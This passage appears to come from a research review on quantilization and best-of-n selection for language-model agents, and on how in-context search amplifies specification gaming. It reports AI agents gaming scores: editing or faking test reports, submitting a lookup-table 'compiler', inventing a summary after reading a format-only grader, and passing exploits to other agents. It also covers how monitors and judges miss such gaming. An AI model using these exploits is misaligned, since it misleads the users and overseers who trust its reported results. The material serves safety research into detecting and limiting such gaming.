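Taylor recognised this problem from the start. In an example from September 2015, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The trusted distribution is uniform in each game, and the fraction *q* is one eighth.

Quantilizing each game separately means picking both numbers at random from the top eighth of the range, 0.875 to 1. Quantilizing the pair means picking at random from the top eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Separate quantilizing has a higher average total, 1.88 against 1.67. But suppose all the hidden harm lies in pairs where both numbers are above 0.875. The trusted distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average, while separate quantilizing produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times as high. Quantilizing the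 pair makes the expected harm only 8 times as high as under the trusted distribution.

Quantilizing each game separately would be fine if the harm in each game depended only on the number chosen in that game, because each game's expected harm, and therefore the total, would be at most eight times its usual level. The single gamed action in the earlier example is close to this case. With four candidates, its rate can't exceed four times the base rate, however many turns there are.

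Taylor thought it dangerous to rely on this assumption and gave an extreme example. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1, and after a million decisions it runs the resulting file as a program. If the file happened to contain the code of a hostile AI, running it would launch that AI. Yet the trader would make no single decision with more than twice the probability that a coin toss would give it. Taylor noted that quantilizing each decision independently wouldn't produce this sequence, because nothing in that process selects for the pattern. The example shows only that limits on the separate decisions can't rule the pattern out.

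Language-model agents meet the assumption for some kinds of harm. Sending one false tip to the police does about the same damage whatever else the agent does. But an agent's turns aren't independent, because each action changes the situation for the next. If a selector favors commands that obtain administrator rights, and the base policy is ten times as likely to propose something destructive once it has them, the selector can increase the damage without ever favoring a destructive command.

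### Limiting how often the agent visits each state

In April 2018, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to tasks in which actions affect later situations. Kosoy used a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them after each action. Each state has a known reward and a hidden penalty, and both add up over time, with later moments usually counting for less. The designer knows only one thing about the penalty, which is that it is low on average under a reference policy, such as the behavior of a person doing the job.

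Kosoy looked for the policy with the best worst case when an opponent places the penalties. As in Taylor's proof, the opponent puts the whole penalty where the agent has departed furthest from the reference. The best policy therefore maximizes

average reward − η × (largest ratio of visits),

where η is the reference policy's average penalty. The last term compares the share of time the agent spends in each state with the share the reference policy spends there and takes the largest ratio. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 5%, the ratio is at least 5. With η = 0.02, the agent could lose at least 0.1 to hidden penalties.

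This approach avoids the multiplication over turns because it limits visits to each state directly. If "the expected answers have been changed" is a state in the model, a ratio of 8 caps the agent's time in that state at eight times the reference level, even if reaching it takes three steps.

Kosoy proved that the best quantilizing policy needs to know only the current state, not the history or the time, if the weight on later moments shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Ordinary optimal policies have this property too, but they never need to choose at random, as this one generally does. No simple rule like "sample from the top tenth" gives the policy, because the agent can't freely choose what share of its time it spends in each state. A computer can still find the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization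 in this setting.

The harm from a language-model agent's next command can depend on anything it has done before, so the safe choice is to treat each complete history as a separate state. The ratio of visits to a history is then the product of the ratios at each turn, and the limit is again *n*ᵀ. A designer could group histories into a few states, for example by whether the agent has changed the tests or gained new permissions, but would have to identify the relevant distinctions beforehand. Kosoy's results also require known transition probabilities, and Kosoy left unknown, partly observed and continuous environments to later work. An agent using a real computer usually faces an environment that is unknown and partly observed.

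### Choosing at random among rewarding states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analysed a different kind of quantilizer in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent has no trusted distribution. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, then goes there and stays. A state is "corrupt" if its observed reward (the proxy score here) differs from its true reward.

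The guarantee relies on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the paper assumes that, for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward above δ. If a share *c* of all states are corrupt, they make up at most *c*/(1 − δ) of the states that the agent picks from. Its average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − *c*/(1 − δ)).

The guaranteed average true reward is highest when the agent's threshold for observed reward is δ = 1 − √*c*, where *c* is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent should accept states with an observed reward of about 0.97 or more, which guarantees an average true reward of about 0.94. Under the same conditions, a maximizer can end up in a corrupt state and get almost no true reward.

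Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard reinforcement learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.01, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer averaged 0.77 at δ = 0.8, the threshold recommended on theoretical grounds.

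With only one goal tile, the quantilizer averaged 0.05 at that threshold, while choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile would give 0.45. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised the average to 0.38. These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to grids with so few rewarding tiles. They show that the method can fail when good options are scarce, even on a very small problem.

The assumptions don't suit language-model agents. A coding agent can't try every state of a computer before choosing one, and it may be unable to recover after deleting something important. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent usually can't stay in any state it likes, except in toy problems and the simplest choice tasks. Their model also fixes in advance which rewards are wrong, but a coding agent can make its score wrong by rewriting its tests. They list rewards corrupted by the agent's own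 actions as an open problem.

They also proposed a general version for agents that have to keep moving between states. Choosing randomly among high-scoring policies isn't enough, because many of them may lead to the same corrupt state by different routes. The general version instead looks for policies that earn their rewards in separate groups of states, then favours those whose rewards come from more states. Its guarantee is usually weak, because an agent that spends much of its time moving between states collects little reward from any one of them. The method is also impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy.

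A coding agent can game the same task by different routes. If nine of the ten top-scoring runs do so by editing the same test file in different ways, a run picked at random from the ten has a 90% chance of gaming the task. A quantilizer's cap still holds, but the relevant base rate is the combined probability of all the ways to edit the file, not the tiny probability of any one.

### Spending a limited amount of selection

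The most direct way to avoid compounding is to select once per run. Carey did this for the three computer-control tasks by treating a whole policy as a single action and ranking each demonstration by its full-episode score. A language-model agent's harness can do the same by choosing among finished runs, if it can copy the environment.

A harness can also select among written plans. The agent writes eight plans, the selector picks one, and the agent carries it out with no further selection. Selection can raise a plan's probability by a factor of at most 8, so any run is at most eight times as likely as if the agent had written a single plan and followed it. This takes little compute and doesn't require copies of the environment. But the selector has to judge the plan before seeing any results, and the agent may still make mistakes in carrying it out.

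If the harness has to select during the run, it can set a limit for the whole run and divide it among the turns. A limit of 64 allows two choices among eight candidates, three among four, or six among two. It makes sense to use these choices where a bad action would do the most damage, such as before deleting data or submitting the work. In the three-step example with fixed timing, choosing among eight candidates at only one step produces the exploit in 0.006% of runs, compared with 0.33% when the harness selects at all three.

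Rejecting bad proposals uses up the limit much more slowly than choosing the best one. The table compares several designs on the earlier example of a 20-turn task with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each turn and a selector that always recognises such mistakes.

| Design | Largest ratio for a run | Proposals drawn | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 20 | 12% |
| Best of 8 whole runs | 8 | 160 | 65% |
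| Best of 2 at three turns | 8 | 23 | 16% |
| Best of 2 at every turn | About 1 million | 40 | 82% |
| Redraw every rejected proposal | 8.2 | 22 on average | 100% |
| At most two redraws per run | 231 | At most 22 | 62% |

Redrawing works well because it leaves the relative likelihoods of the acceptable actions unchanged. If the selector rejects a tenth of the proposals, the others become only 1/0.9 times as likely, which compounds to a factor of 8.2 over 20 turns. Best-of-two can double the probability of the acceptable action the selector ranks highest at every turn, even when there is no mistake to avoid. In the three-step example, a selector that rejected a tenth of all proposals could raise the rate of the exploit only from 0.0008% to 0.0011%.

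The limit of 8.2 depends on the selector rejecting no more than a tenth of the proposals in any situation. If it rejected 90% of them at some turn, the remaining actions would become ten times as likely at that turn alone. A designer who can't rule this out can limit the number of redraws instead. There are 231 ways to distribute at most two redraws over 20 turns, including using none. Each way adds at most the run's original probability to its probability under selection, so selection can make a run at most 231 times as likely, even if the selector is malicious. But after using both redraws, the agent has to accept any fatal mistake it proposes.

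## Mild selection when each candidate has already been optimized

The limits on best-of-n and quantilization cover only the selector's choice among candidates. Before that, an agent usually reasons through several approaches, runs the project's tests, revises whatever failed and submits only the result. If this private search has made gaming common among the candidates, selecting mildly among them does little to make it rare.

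### The inner and outer factors

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of a candidate under a trusted distribution, such as first drafts by careful engineers. The base policy π here includes all of the agent's reasoning and revision, and *Q* is again the distribution after selection. Then

*Q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) = [π(*a*)/*p*(*a*)] × [*Q*(*a*)/π(*a*)].

The first ratio on the right is the inner factor, which measures how far in-context optimization has moved the agent from the trusted distribution. The second is the outer factor, which measures the selector's effect. Best-of-n caps the outer factor at *n*, and a quantilizer caps it at 1/*q*, but neither limits the inner factor. If careful engineers would game the tests in 0.1% of drafts and the optimized agent does so in 30%, the inner factor is 300. Choosing the best of four by test count then raises the rate to 76%, an outer factor of 2.5. Gaming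 is now 760 times as common as in the trusted distribution, even though the outer factor is below its cap of four.

Ordinary trial and error can produce altered checks in 30% of an agent's submissions. In the running example, the agent alters the check in 2% of its patches. Suppose it privately writes 18 independent patches, runs the tests on each and submits the one that passes the most tests. It then submits an altered check 30.5% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁸), and nearly all its other submissions are real fixes. A harness that picks the best of four such submissions by the same test count has in effect picked the best of 72 patches, so it selects an altered check about 77% of the time. The harness's selection has no benefit, because the agent has already discarded the patches that don't work.

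Agents don't search quite like this, because a draft revised after a failed test depends on that failure and so isn't independent of earlier drafts. An agent may also discard a patch that alters the tests because it decides that altering them is cheating, which makes the inner factor smaller. We therefore have to measure whether in-context optimization increases gaming.

### When 30% of candidates game the score

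Suppose 30% of an agent's submissions game the tests and the other 70% are real fixes. The best selection rule depends on how the submissions that game the tests rank by score against the real fixes.

| Rule | Gaming if the score ranks it first | Gaming if the score ranks it last |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30% | 30% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.9 | 33% | 22% |
| Random pick from the top 2 of 4 | 55% | 4.6% |
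| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| Best of 4 | 76% | 0.8% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 100% | 0% |

If gaming actions score highest, the 0.1-quantilizer selects one every time. Its bound of ten times the base rate exceeds 100% here, so it doesn't prevent this. Keeping the rate at or below 40% would require *q* to be at least 0.75, so the selector could discard no more than a quarter of the distribution.

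If the score ranks gaming last, harder selection is safer. When 30% of candidates are gaming, best-of-four selects one of them only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Picking at random from the top two of the same four does so nearly six times as often. Wachi and colleagues likewise found with their safety filter that milder selection gives up some protection when the score is good. That can be a reasonable trade when gaming is rare among the candidates. At 30%, few designers would accept the rate of gaming even with no selection, so they need either better candidates or a selector that can detect gaming.

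### What reasoning and feedback do to the gaming rate

More reasoning seems to increase specification gaming slightly. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where a model can score well by unintended means, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. All six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model gamed less in at least one setting when it reasoned more. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

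One of their transcripts shows how a model can optimize against a score before submitting anything. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary in the right format.

Training affected gaming more than the amount of reasoning did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the gaming rate rose by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. If the trusted distribution is the model before this training, the change is also part of the inner factor, and limiting the reasoning on each task won't undo it.

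*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that written-out reasoning strengthened internal signals associated with gaming in some Llama and Falcon models that the researchers had made partly misaligned. The effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen models. These signals are only indirect evidence about what a model will do.

Feedback from failed tests has a modest effect on average. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models often revised their code to suit faulty test feedback when they could change only the code.

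#### The 2024 studies

The idea that a model can game a score without a change to its weights became prominent in 2024. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. This cycle ran five times. Human readers scored the same essays with the same rubric.

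With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Shared context therefore seems to have mattered more than the use of a language model as judge. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores tended to rise in later rounds.

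A different team, Alexander Pan and colleagues, studied feedback loops in the same year. As Pan and colleagues summarize that work, a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score didn't measure, whereas the essay judge gave inaccurate scores for the quality it was supposed to measure.

### SpecBench and longer searches

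Coding agents now search for much longer than five rounds. *SpecBench*, released in May 2026, tests them on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests, most of which combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. *SpecBench* measures the gap between the two sets, which is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

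The researchers ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with three search strategies:

- Linear keeps revising one program and submits the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises step by step, but it keeps the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE grows a tree of programs and repeatedly works on the one with the best visible score.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests under almost every combination, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and held-out tests under all three strategies. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no strategy was reliably safer across agents.

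The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search. It grew in the later steps with AIDE and Linear, and was flatter with Autoresearch. The gap in the worst tenth of runs often widened as the search went on. The 90th-percentile gap also rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In one AIDE run, Codex had to write a C compiler. An early version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version, the 2,900-line lookup table described earlier, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the lookup table. A harness that ran AIDE four times and selected mildly among the four final programs still couldn't recover the real compiler, because AIDE had already discarded it.

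Such deliberate exploits were rare and don't account for most of the gap. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Since nearly every program passes the visible tests, the gap is close to the failure rate on the harder held-out tests, which would explain why weaker models have larger gaps. The gap is a better measure of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality than of how often agents cheat. Whether or not agents cheat, the visible tests give a selector little basis for choosing between candidates.

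Adding visible tests that combine features narrowed the gap between visible and held-out pass rates in some tasks and widened it in others. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. A 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with heavy testing against a large standard suite, still passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but often accepted invalid ones, which the suite never checked.

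An earlier study, in an appendix to *SpecBench*, followed agents speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was a kernel's speed in isolation, and the true measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may not be gaming, because a kernel can be faster but too small a part of the training to affect its overall speed.

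In the same study, agents were asked to review their own search for signs of gaming whenever the visible score improved. This reduced gaming on the kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but gaming on a set of algorithm problems rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-review is therefore an unreliable way to limit the inner factor.

### A search that reduced gaming

In September 2026, many of the same researchers reported a search with the opposite result. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. Each new version worked on a set of research tasks and could see some scores, but not the grade its results received on held-out data. The system kept a version only if that grade beat the best so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

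The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They counted a case as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in real training, crashed or lost over half of that speedup. The original agent gamed 55% of the cases, a version from about halfway through gamed 39%, and the final version gamed 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years gamed 39%.

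This is evidence against the idea that more optimization always brings more gaming, but it comes from only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the decline is about nine cases. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. One likely contributor is an instruction, added to every code-writing prompt, that a private test set would decide the score. Another change, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it.

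The result fits the right-hand column of the earlier table, where hard selection helps because gaming gets a low score. The system always kept the agent with the highest grade, but the agents couldn't see the data behind that grade while they worked. It also chose among agents rather than among answers to one task. The final agent still gamed nearly a third of the kernels, so a harness that chose among its outputs by visible speed would be in roughly the 30% case.

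The agent and grader weren't fully separated. The final agent included a patch for a held-out scoring script that had been crashing on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but the ability to make it may also allow an agent to weaken its grader.

### Candidates that learn from one another

The cap of *n* requires each candidate, taken by itself, to come from the same base policy. The candidates don't have to be independent, because adding up their separate chances gives the same cap either way. Independence does affect how much selection can help. If four candidates are always identical, an agent that games 30% of the time will still do so after selection, whether the score is bad or the reviewer is careful. With four independent candidates, a careful reviewer could reduce that rate to 0.8%.

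The cap no longer holds when candidates learn from earlier attempts. Suppose the first candidate has a 2% chance of gaming, and each honest failure doubles the chance for the next one, giving 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% for four candidates. A selector that favours gaming then finds a gamed candidate 27.3% of the time. With four independent draws from the original policy, the rate would be 7.8%, just under the cap of 8%. The usual formula for KL divergence also fails, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution.

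Learning can also carry over from one task to the next. Wahi points out that a single best-of-n call does not affect later calls, whereas a revised prompt or a shared memory can carry an exploit into them. In one production system, an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

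*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied how exploits spread between agents. The researchers trained two small open models to solve programming problems under a test system with known weaknesses. One learned to add a file that reports failed tests as passed, and the other learned to end the test program before it could record a failure. The researchers then gave other models three, five or ten of these agents' passing submissions as reference code for different problems. They counted a new submission as gaming only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak test system and failed a stricter one.

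With ten references from the agent that faked test reports, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 17.4% and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Although GPT-5.5 rarely gamed its first attempt, it used an exploit in 24.9% of the cases where that attempt failed and it received the test output. Exploits also spread through plans. Llama 3.3 70B gamed 40.9% of the problems when a gaming agent wrote the plan and revised it after each failure, but almost none when an untrained copy of the planner did so.

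Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit grows as each agent learns from the last one's passing submissions. If a small share *x* of these submissions contain the exploit, the next agent's share is about *R*·*x*, where

*R* = *k*·θ/*u*.

Here *k* is the number of references, θ is the chance that an agent games after seeing exactly one gamed reference, and *u* is its chance of passing without the exploit when it has seen none. With five references and θ = 0.1, an agent that passes 80% of its tasks has *R* = 0.6, so the exploit dies out. On harder tasks, where it passes only 20%, *R* is 2.5 and the exploit spreads because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

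For Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks it usually failed, the estimated *R* was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the references had comments justifying the exploit. Without such comments, *R* was below 1. When the researchers mixed in enough honest solutions to make up about 69% of the potential references, the exploit disappeared from all three test chains by the third agent.

These rates come from an unfavourable case. The researchers trained their source agents to game, first on documents about the exploits and then by rewarding them through the weak test system. Agents that had only one of the two kinds of training passed on almost no gaming. The study therefore shows that gaming can spread this way, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use. Gaming could spread by the same route in any harness that shows an agent its earlier successful attempts.

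Another of their experiments shows the value of independent candidates. One gaming agent and three clean ones solved the same task separately, and another model combined their work into a final answer. The exploit almost never reached the final answer if at least one clean agent's submission had also passed the tests, but with some models it often reached it if none had passed.

### Separating the search from the score

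Designers can weaken the link between the agent's search and the selector's score in three ways.

| Remedy | What the agent sees while working | What the selector uses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample before feedback | The task and perhaps the tests, but no results | The test results | Indirect |
| Hide the score | The task, but not the tests | The hidden tests | Direct, for single runs |
| Select on hidden evidence | The visible tests and their results | Held-out tests or a separate judge | Partial |

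#### Sampling before feedback

The harness draws all its candidates from the same starting context and runs the tests only afterwards. The candidates all come from one fixed distribution, so selection can multiply the agent's rate of gaming in first drafts by at most *n*. This setup removes the effect of feedback but not the effects of training or private reasoning. The inner factor returns if the agent revises the winning candidate afterwards.

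None of these studies tested this remedy together with selection. The closest evidence, from Zhong and colleagues' experiment with repeated submissions, suggests that withholding feedback would lower both cheating and honest success by a few points. The benefit could be larger when an exploit is already in the agent's context, as it was for GPT-5.5 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. But a first draft of a large program may be of little use if the agent has never run it.

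A less drastic measure is to let the agent end a task by reporting that it needs human attention. When Zhong and colleagues allowed this, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

#### Hiding the score

Researchers have tested this remedy most directly. As the first section described, hiding the tests from agents almost eliminated successful cheating but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. METR also found that o3 gamed far more often on tasks where it could read the scoring function, although those tasks differed in other ways too. These results come from single runs, so they show a lower gaming rate among candidates but not how selection would change that rate.

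An agent can still infer what a hidden score rewards. This is probably easiest when the selector is the same model as the agent, since both may misjudge work in the same way. Pan and colleagues suspected that their essay author and judge shared such errors.

#### Selecting on evidence the agent can't see

In this approach, the agent keeps its visible tests, and the selector ranks the finished candidates by a different measure. In the C compiler run, ranking by the held-out tests would have put the real compiler (43%) above the lookup table (0%). The self-improvement study is the largest test of this approach so far, but it chose between agents rather than single answers.

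The hidden evidence can also come from a language-model judge. In *EvilGenie*, the researchers found such judges much more effective than held-out tests at detecting gaming, and they stopped using the held-out tests for some agents. Withholding the visible score from the judge may also help. Most judges accepted more gamed submissions when Hu and colleagues told them that a submission had passed the weak test system. Even the judges that accepted almost no gamed submissions rejected some honest solutions.

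Hidden evidence also loses its value if it leaks. If a harness stores the winning candidates in shared memory, later agents have examples of what the hidden tests reward and can learn to satisfy those tests too.

The benefit of this remedy depends on how much gaming the judge detects. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. Suppose 30% of candidates game the tests, and the judge ranks those it detects last and those it misses first. If it detects 88% of the gaming, the top-ranked of four candidates games the tests 14% of the time, compared with 30% for a candidate chosen at random. If it detects only half, the rate is 48%, and the designer would do better to choose at random.
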